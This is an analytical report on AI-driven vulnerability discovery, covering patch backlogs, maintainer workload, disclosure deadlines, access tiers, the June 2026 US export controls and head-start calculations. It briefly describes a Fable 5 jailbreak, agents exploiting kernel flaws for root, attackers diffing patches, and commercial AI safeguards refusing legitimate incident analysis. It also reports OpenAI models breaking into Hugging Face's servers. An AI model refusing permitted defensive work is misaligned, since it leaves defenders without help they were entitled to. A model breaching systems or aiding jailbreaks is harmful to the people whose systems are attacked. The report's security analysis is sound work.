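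These totals count flaws found, not flaws fixed, so none of them gives a repair rate. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the repair never appears in Anthropic's public records. Anthropic does publish a count of patches for the open-source flaws it reports itself, which was 629 in early November. Dividing that count by the 129,000 flaws would not give a meaningful repair rate, because the two figures cover different sets of software.

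Partners may well fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. They own the code and have paid staff, and many use the model to write patches. Epoch AI's *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high and critical vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually disclose flaws in their own products once they have a fix, so the jump suggests more repairs as well as more discoveries. The figures don't show how many of those flaws an AI model found.

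### Confirming flaws and rating their severity

The open-source findings are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them, last updated on 2 November. By then its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws in a year. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, whose researchers reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. More than 31,000 had not been reviewed. Anthropic says this review step limits the pace of the whole process.

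Anthropic's 94.2% figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code, so it isn't the share of reports worth acting on. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The models also tend to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings rated high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the rating was wrong for nearly four in ten of the findings they examined.

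By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 (63%) that it sent directly, without the outside firms' independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic's disclosure policy states that a human researcher has generally confirmed the findings it reports, and its own staff may have looked at some of those sent directly.

### The work for maintainers

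Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In February, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving a large number of AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The reports later became much better, but there were still many of them. Stenberg said in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), that each report takes hours to days to assess. Good reports take longer than bad ones, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance, and several people running the same tools may report the same flaw. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

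For curl, then, most of the work is deciding whether a report matters. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, leaves that decision to the maintainers. Open-source projects that opt in get free periodic scans, with results sent to them without human review. Anthropic built it because its reviewers couldn't keep up. By launch they had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

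curl joined in late October. On 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports in one email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened to the 45:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The suggested change in the last report would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

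91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high in quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability. Curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the same scanner would probably find worse flaws in a neglected project.

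Stenberg complained that the reports were far too long. Many came with suggested patches, a few of which were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. By 18 November, 13 days after the email, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That was fast, but it took a lot of effort for five minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

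Other maintainers are in a worse position. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

### Disclosure deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, a deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the private report. Anthropic has been using a 90-day limit, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

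Shorter deadlines make sense if other people will soon find the same flaws, since keeping a flaw secret for 90 days does little good when an attacker with a similar model can find it in a week. Stenberg thought someone else would probably have reported curl's bugs if Anthropic hadn't. About a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found this autumn were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*.

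But a shorter deadline doesn't give a project more maintainers. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and then to publish when the deadline passes. A volunteer could return from a month's holiday to find a critical flaw in their program public and unpatched. Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace before it sends a project large numbers of findings, and to defer to maintainers in most disagreements about severity. The promise about pace will matter more under the new deadlines, since a small team that receives 40 reports at once would have to fix them all in the same few weeks.

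Curl no longer keeps minor flaws secret. Stenberg filed all 45 reports as public issues so that anyone could help assess them and fix the flaws, and he spread the filings over several days to ease the load on his team. Attackers can read the reports too, but the extra help is probably worth more than secrecy for flaws this minor.

### How many flaws have patches

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded what the dashboard showed in May, which makes it possible to compare two dates.

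| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The share with a patch doubled, but the number of reported flaws without one rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic's count of patches grew by about three a day, while its count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports even if no new ones arrived.

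This probably makes the delay look worse than it is. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. In comments reported by SecurityWeek in May, Anthropic explained that it also misses some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then relies on Claude to spot the change. But it acknowledged that the low number reflected a genuine problem, and that Mythos Preview was adding to the load on an already overloaded system. A fairer measure would count how many of the flaws reported in one month had a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days.

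*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of hashes that lets anyone check later whether Anthropic has changed its description of a finding. On 2 November the ledger had only 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. It isn't clear why the ledger showed 217 fixes when the dashboard, updated the same day, showed 629. By either count, the great majority of reported flaws had no known patch.

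VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that a finding matches another of Anthropic's own. The rise therefore suggests that Anthropic had been counting some bugs twice. That is a fair criticism of its earlier totals, but it is little evidence that others were fixing the flaws first. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates in November, which lowered three of its totals.

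### Supplying patches as well as reports

OpenAI's largest attempt to supply fixes is for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated process in which scout and analyst agents look for flaws. Later stages validate each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and draft a patch. In one run the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). These 948 are local privilege-escalation flaws, which let an attacker who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it.

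Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calculates that the run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. That excludes the time kernel maintainers must spend deciding whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw and whether it breaks anything else.

Fadilpašić's headline says OpenAI "found and patched" the flaws, but OpenAI claims only to have generated patches. It says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly. In August it had also announced more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular kernel that it didn't name. If that was Linux, many of those flaws may be among the 948, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice.

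Other projects pay people to do more of the work before a maintainer gets involved. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits' engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write patches, while the maintainers decide what to accept and how to disclose the flaws. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, including curl and Python, and proposed 64 code changes (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026)).

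In a similar pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team could plausibly get through.

This approach is better for maintainers than sending them everything the model produces, but it needs skilled people, who have to be paid. In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million in grants through the Linux Foundation to help maintainers assess and repair reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. Since then, most of what the AI companies have offered defenders is usage credits. These cover the cost of running a model, which helps with drafting patches, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing those patches.

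### When a patch reveals the flaw

Releasing a patch starts a race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw it reveals. The patch for the V8 flaw restores a missing check at one point in the compiler. Because V8's code is public, an attacker can find that point by comparing the versions before and after the patch. The attacker then works out which values the unpatched version lets through and writes a web page that supplies one. They don't have to search millions of lines of code for the flaw, which was the hardest part of the original work.

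AI models can speed this up, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote the React exploit for vetted users. An attacker using an open-weight model could try the same without anyone's approval, though perhaps less successfully.

In open-source projects, the race can start before users have anything to install. Maintainers usually fix the main version of the code first, where anyone can see the change, and then copy the fix into the older versions that people run. Sometimes they miss a version. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses these "backport gaps", which used to be very hard to find but are now easy to spot. Some of Anthropic's early findings had a related problem. In February, a message quoted in *Re: OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) noted that the fixes for two of three flaws Anthropic had publicised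 weren't in any release.

Anthropic's dashboard describes the 629 patches as fixes that maintainers have created and released, but its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that it is in the main code but not yet in a release. Anthropic also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published installation figures, which would be hard to produce because nobody keeps a list of every machine that runs a given open-source program.

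Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to update. The delay keeps a ready-made explanation from less skilled attackers, but a capable attacker may need only the patch, which is already public. Maintainers can also release a fix without mentioning security, which attracts less attention but gives users no reason to install it quickly.

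The remaining option is to install patches faster. Anthropic has urged organisations to test and deploy updates more quickly, and Oracle has moved to monthly fixes for critical flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). But customers benefit from this schedule only if they can keep up with it. A hospital may need two weeks to check that an update doesn't interfere with its medical equipment, and skipping the check could harm patients. Meanwhile, the hospital can disconnect the affected system from the internet or restrict access to it, and keep detailed logs so that staff notice if someone gets in anyway.

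## Dividing access among organisations and countries

AI companies can't approve every defender at once. Each new user takes time to vet, uses computing power and adds an account that an attacker could steal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have therefore had to choose whom to admit first, and for part of June 2026 the US government made that choice for Anthropic.

### Four possible rules

A company could give access first to the makers of the most widely used software. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, it protects everyone who installs the update, including people whose employers would never get into a restricted-access programme. The company could instead put critical services such as power, water and hospitals first, because people may die if these fail. A third option is to favour the organisations with the weakest defences, where a model might find flaws that nobody has looked for. Or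 the company could admit whoever can pay for the model and has the staff to use it.

A browser maker, a national grid operator, a small town's water utility and an investment fund with a large security team would each come first under one of these rules. The utility has the weakest defences, but often because it has no security staff, so it would have nobody to fix the flaws the model found. It probably also bought its software from a supplier, so it may not have the source code or the right to change it. The fund could start using the model immediately, but this would mostly benefit its own clients.

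Any sensible rule therefore includes some check that applicants can act on what the model finds. But a company that gives this check too much weight will admit the organisations that need help least.

Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners mainly for the reach of their software, and added critical services in June. It estimated that, for most partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not publish that figure as an entry requirement. Choosing partners by the number of people affected favours global suppliers and large countries. A blackout across all of Poland, for example, would affect fewer than 40 million people. The number also leaves out how badly each person would suffer. An attack that harms a few hundred hospital patients could do more damage than one that leaks millions of people's email addresses.

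OpenAI gives weight to an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. This also favours applicants who work on widely used software, but OpenAI let individuals apply from the start. Google began Fairwind with governments and trusted partners, which seems closest to putting critical services first.

### Who got in and when

| 2026 | Who could get access | Rule this mostly reflects |
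|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI: individuals who verify their identity, and invited organisations | Ability to use the model |
| April | Anthropic: 11 named partners and more than 40 other builders and maintainers of critical software | Widely used software |
| May | OpenAI: defenders of critical infrastructure, and several large European companies | Critical services |
| June | Anthropic: about 150 more organisations, including power, water, health and communications | Critical services and widely used software |
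| September | Google: governments and trusted partners | Critical services |
| Early October | Anthropic: individual researchers, bug hunters and open-source maintainers | Ability to use the model |
| 8 October | Anthropic: infrastructure operators, through the firms that protect them; free scans for open-source projects | Weakest defences, in part |

Large technology firms and banks were among the first to get access from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The 11 partners Anthropic named in April were all American, according to AllSides' *Anthropic's New A.I. Model Sets Off Global Alarms* (2026), and within two weeks organisations and governments around the world were urgently seeking access.

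Price has since become less of a barrier. Anthropic now charges $8 per million tokens sent to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it produces, 68% less than Glasswing participants paid for Mythos Preview. A job that sends ten million tokens and gets back two million would have cost $500 in April and costs $160 now. Many small organisations could afford that, but fewer are likely to have someone who can run the job, check the answers and repair the flaws.

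### What small organisations still lack

Anthropic's main attempt to deal with this shortage of staff is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October. Anthropic provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to firms that already protect infrastructure, and those firms find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The 11 founding partners are four consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five security firms (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber) and two equipment makers (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation).

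A water utility can benefit from a partner's access without passing Anthropic's vetting or learning to run a model. A partner that makes industrial equipment can do more, because it can repair a product once for all the plants that use it. Anthropic (2026) is starting with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It admits that Glasswing hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

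The utility still has to be a customer of one of these firms, or become one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic announced the programme without specifying whether the partners would get the models free or who would cover the computing costs. If the partners pay, they will presumably pass some of the cost on to utilities. Sabin also notes that it is unclear how fixes will be tested and installed without interrupting power or water.

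Anthropic describes the founding partners as a small group from which it hopes to learn what works. It acknowledges that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). One likely example is an old controller that its manufacturer no longer supports. A model may find a flaw in it, but nobody will issue a patch, and the utility needs money to replace it.

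Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that, in a separate scheme, Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million in usage credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000 each. If every recipient got $100,000, the fund would cover 150 of the country's tens of thousands of governments. By comparison, if Anthropic evenly divided the $100 million it committed to Glasswing, each of the roughly 200 participants would get $500,000.

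Credits reduce the cost of using a model, but a town that receives them still needs approval to use a restricted one. It must also meet the login and key-management rules, which depend on someone looking after its computer accounts. Open-source volunteers mainly lack time, and free scans can add to their work.

A public agency could fill part of this gap. In the United States that would normally be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps infrastructure operators defend themselves. But the Trump administration had cut its budget and staff by April and proposed further cuts, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Large companies can deal with Anthropic directly, so the cuts probably hurt small operators more, since they have nobody else to advise them.

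### What the US government wants for itself

The US government set out its own claim to early access in two documents in June. On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the White House published an executive order that lets the government preview certain models before anyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by cyber policy researcher Louise Marie Hurel, examines the order. AI companies take part voluntarily, and the preview can last 30 days. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders can't check whether the government applies it consistently.

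The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June. In it, President Trump directed the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role (the "national security enterprise") to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security professionals "without delay". He gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to speed up their purchasing, with the aim of closing the gap between the models the public can use and those their own staff have.

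The memorandum gives military analysts a claim to the best models, but it contains no instruction to give models to banks, power companies, hospitals or open-source maintainers. It mentions allies only in a passage on sharing US intelligence about foreign AI. Private companies appear mainly as suppliers, or as AI developers that need protection from theft.

Trump also wanted contracts to ensure that no company could "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI systems on which American forces depend, without the government's knowledge and approval. He evidently saw the danger of relying on a model that someone else can switch off. Foreign organisations discovered a week later that they have no similar protection.

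*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) argues that the US government should extend its commitment to private defenders. Its main example is Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July. The security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI services, but the services' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

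Ondrejka is the technology chief of a company that sells AI planning software to military commands, and he discloses that it could profit from the changes he wants. He also concedes that vetted access doesn't remove the danger, since an intruder can steal an approved user's credentials. The example is still strong, because an American company that urgently needed help with an attack by an American company's models got it from a Chinese model it could use without anyone's approval.

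The US government also helps decide who else gets access, because its officials vet applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier together with the company. The officials may know things Anthropic can't find out, such as whether a foreign intelligence service secretly controls an applicant. This is a good reason to involve them before anyone gets permission to attack a power grid's controls, even in a test. But a French or Japanese grid operator that wants this tier needs approval from both a foreign company and a foreign government, and may have to describe its weak points to both.

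### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

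Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the order covered foreign engineers working in California.

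This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It may not have been lawful, because users of Mythos 5 receive only its answers and not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether the company exports anything by providing those answers. Export control experts told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the regulations don't cover remote access.

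The government could respond that remote access to a model gives a foreign hacker most of what a copy of it would. That is a good argument for Congress to regulate remote access, but a weaker argument that existing rules already grant that power.

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a Fable 5 jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws found this way as minor and already known, and reported that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

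Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak. But even a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been a poor reason to cut off vetted users of Mythos 5, because they already had a version with fewer safeguards. A fear that some of those users were foreign and might pass on their access would explain the order better. On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

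The government reversed course in stages:

| Date | Decision | Effect on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign national | Anthropic switches it off for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce waives the licence for a list of approved organisations | More than 100 US institutions can return |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No licence needed for foreign users |
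| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic again decides which organisations to admit |

The figure of more than 100 institutions comes from a Semafor report cited by Moon (2026) in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to DW. The waiver of 26 June also covered their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Nationality had affected access on 12 June, but under the waiver access depended on the employer. For four days, a Spanish engineer at an approved American bank could legally use Mythos 5, while one doing the same job at a bank in Madrid could not.

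The waiver also suggests that the government could have spared many defenders the two-week interruption. Anthropic already had a list of vetted organisations on 12 June, and Lutnick could have exempted them in his first letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. A review might have delayed the order, but it would have given agencies that work with infrastructure operators a chance to warn how the order would affect those operators.

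Members of Congress also asked who decides whether to restore access, what criteria they use, and whether other AI developers have received or will receive similar orders (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

American officials could also lose access suddenly. Parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 in June amid the government's separate dispute with Anthropic over whether the company is a supply-chain risk, according to a Nextgov headline, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

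### Access outside the United States

Both main programmes admitted foreign organisations. According to *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* (Cole, 2026), OpenAI announced European participants in May, including Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica, the British security firm Sophos and the German online broker Scalable Capital. Most of these are large businesses, so OpenAI's European list resembles its American one. Anthropic added some foreign organisations in June and planned to reach more countries.

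Cole warns that a company's ability to defend itself may come to depend on an outside provider's access rules and plans. A bank that trains its staff on one restricted model and builds its incident procedures around it can't easily switch to another during an attack. This risk became real when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access because of the June order, which had nothing to do with the agency's conduct.

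European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France soon afterwards. According to Hurel, they didn't discuss the order, and the meeting was inconclusive. She argues that such restrictions will push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. The European Commission had just proposed measures to expand Europe's computing infrastructure and support home-grown AI tools, and a group of British companies had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba.

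Some of these projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, since governments also want the jobs and the prestige. They won't soon replace a model like Mythos 5.2, but a weaker model is enough to protect a defender against a sudden cut-off if it can keep urgent work going. Hugging Face's experience suggests that an open-weight model can already do this for some tasks. The defending organisation has to install and test the model before an emergency, and its own staff have to run it safely.

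### Whether to keep access concentrated

The best argument for concentrating access is that it can protect organisations that don't have access themselves. A water utility that never gets a restricted model still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows or Cisco repairs its network equipment, provided someone installs the updates. Fifty skilled partners could begin this work within days, while vetting 50,000 small organisations would have taken months and given attackers many more accounts to steal. Starting with the most widely used software was probably right for the first weeks of a new capability.

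The argument gets weaker the longer a programme runs. Software makers can't fix a hospital's badly configured network or a program a regional power company wrote for itself. They also have less reason to look at products used mainly in countries where they do little business. A national supplier of hospital software in Kenya could be vital there yet rank low by worldwide reach. If companies admit partners only by reach, these gaps will remain however many flaws the partners find.

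Concentration also has commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and are founding partners in the infrastructure programme. They may well be good choices, because they already protect many organisations. But a smaller security firm without access has to compete with companies that have had the best models for months, and customers may end up with fewer suppliers. Hurel points out that a place on a list of trusted partners can itself be valuable.

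She criticises AI companies and the US government for setting tiers separately, without shared public criteria or a clear way to challenge a decision, though she doesn't object to tiers as such. She proposes that they first agree on minimum disclosures, common terms for access levels and published criteria for trusted status, and leave formal standards for later because those take years. Governments could keep some details secret.

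Published criteria would let a European grid operator find out, before applying for access to an American model, whether its location or ownership rules it out and what it would have to change. The criteria wouldn't give the operator a right to the model, and the US government could still override them in an emergency. A promise to give approved defenders notice before withdrawing a model, except where someone has misused it, would help at least as much. In June, even two weeks' notice would have been enough to move urgent work elsewhere.

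## Testing whether selective access improves security

A restricted-access programme keeps a strong model from many honest defenders as well as from attackers. It makes people safer only if delaying the attackers prevents more harm than those defenders could have prevented with the model.

### The head-start argument

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described much of this approach before any of the programmes existed. In a May 2025 report, its researchers introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI with strong cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They also proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners eleven months later. In *Beyond Glasswing*, two of the researchers, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026),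 compare restricted access to a quarantine, which buys time but doesn't cure the disease.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, contains a similar argument. It describes a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same abilities.

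The argument rests on three premises:

1. Defenders gain more from these models than attackers do.
2. Attackers lack an equally good tool for a while.
3. Defenders get fixes installed during that time.

Selective access gives defenders no useful head start if attackers already have an equal tool or if fixes arrive too late. If attackers gain more from the models than defenders do, a head start can still delay the harm, but defenders will be worse off than before once the head start ends.

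### An illustrative calculation

Suppose attackers will find every flaw the restricted model can find as soon as they have an equally good model. Defenders fix flaws at a rate r, roughly the share of the remaining flaws they fix each month. If their head start lasts L months, the share of flaws still open when it ends is e^(−rL). The values below are invented to show how the result changes.

With a six-month head start, 55% of the flaws remain at r = 0.1 and 17% at r = 0.3. If no fixes arrive for the first three months because people have to confirm the flaws and write patches, 41% remain even at r = 0.3.

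The table adds other complications one at a time, keeping r at 0.3 and the planned head start at six months.

| Change to the example | Share open when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Fixes begin arriving after three months | 41% |
| Attackers get the model through a leak after two months | 55% |
| Developers add five new flaws a month for every 100 at the start | 30% |
| Users take two months on average to install a released patch | 34% |

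In the last row, half of the 34% are flaws with a patch that some users haven't installed. Attackers who study patches can exploit these without waiting for a better model. New flaws also limit what any head start can achieve. If five appeared each month, the total would never fall below about 17 for every 100 flaws at the start, however long attackers had to wait.

Doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the head start, because the formula multiplies the two. AI companies can probably do more to speed up repair than to lengthen the head start, since they don't control when their rivals release models.

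Whether restricted access improves security depends most on the assumption that attackers start without an equal tool, and dropping that assumption can reverse the answer. Suppose a public release would bring in many more defenders, who would fix flaws at r = 0.3 from the first day, while a restricted programme would manage only r = 0.1 for six months and 0.3 after that. The risk then depends on how long each flaw stays open while attackers can find it.

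| Policy | Average time a flaw is open to attackers |
|---|---|
| Public release on the first day | 3.3 months |
| Restriction, and attackers lack an equal model for six months | 1.8 months |
| Restriction, but attackers have had an equal model all along | 6.3 months |

Restriction almost halves the exposure if attackers have to wait, and almost doubles it if they don't.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the timing as random. Approved defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ per year, and attackers get an adequate substitute at a rate λ. If the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years, the chance that defenders finish before either event is

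μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the restriction lasts a year. The defenders' chance of finishing first is 11%, and restricting the model permanently would barely raise it. But under Commey's main assumptions, defenders take about five months and attackers just over a year, so a one-year restriction gives defenders about a 70% chance of finishing first.

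Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. A period of defender-only access followed by release came out best in 31% of them, and permanent restriction in 18%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Permanent restriction came out best in 8% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. Release in this analysis means letting anyone download the model, which is riskier than selling the public a filtered version, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

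### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The offence-defence balance compares what attackers and defenders gain for their effort. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* lists two advantages for defenders: they can give an AI agent direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones. OpenAI charts the resulting head start but labels the curves as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

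Access to the code gives a company an advantage in defending its private software. This advantage is much smaller for open-source software such as Linux or V8, because attackers can read the same code. Defenders of open-source software still have the advantage that one repair can permanently remove a flaw for everybody who installs it. They can also use a model to check new code before releasing it, which would lower the number of new flaws in the calculation.

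Attackers have less work to do, though. They may need only one usable flaw, and it doesn't matter to them if an exploit crashes some machines, while a defender's patch has to work everywhere. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, which disrupted airports around the world. As of June 2026, they thought AI had sped up finding flaws much more than developing patches.

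The balance also depends on who is defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations with outdated or weak defences. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so many of these organisations escaped attention. If AI does much of the attackers' work, smaller targets become worth attacking. Google could become more secure while a hospital with old equipment becomes less secure, even if both use the same models.

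The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI will favour attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term, but notes that there is little systematic analysis of either. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it wrote that success could "enable a permanent advantage for defenders". Such an advantage seems plausible for software with an active maintainer and automatic updates, but is doubtful for devices that nobody patches, since a better model only makes their flaws easier to find.

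### How far other models trail

The length of the head start depends on the attacker. Attackers still have to get past the safeguards on a rival company's closed model, so the release of a comparable open-weight model is a better measure of when almost anyone can use an ability freely.

Closed rivals quickly caught up with Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%. Anthropic's head start over attackers able to jailbreak GPT-5.5 lasted only weeks.

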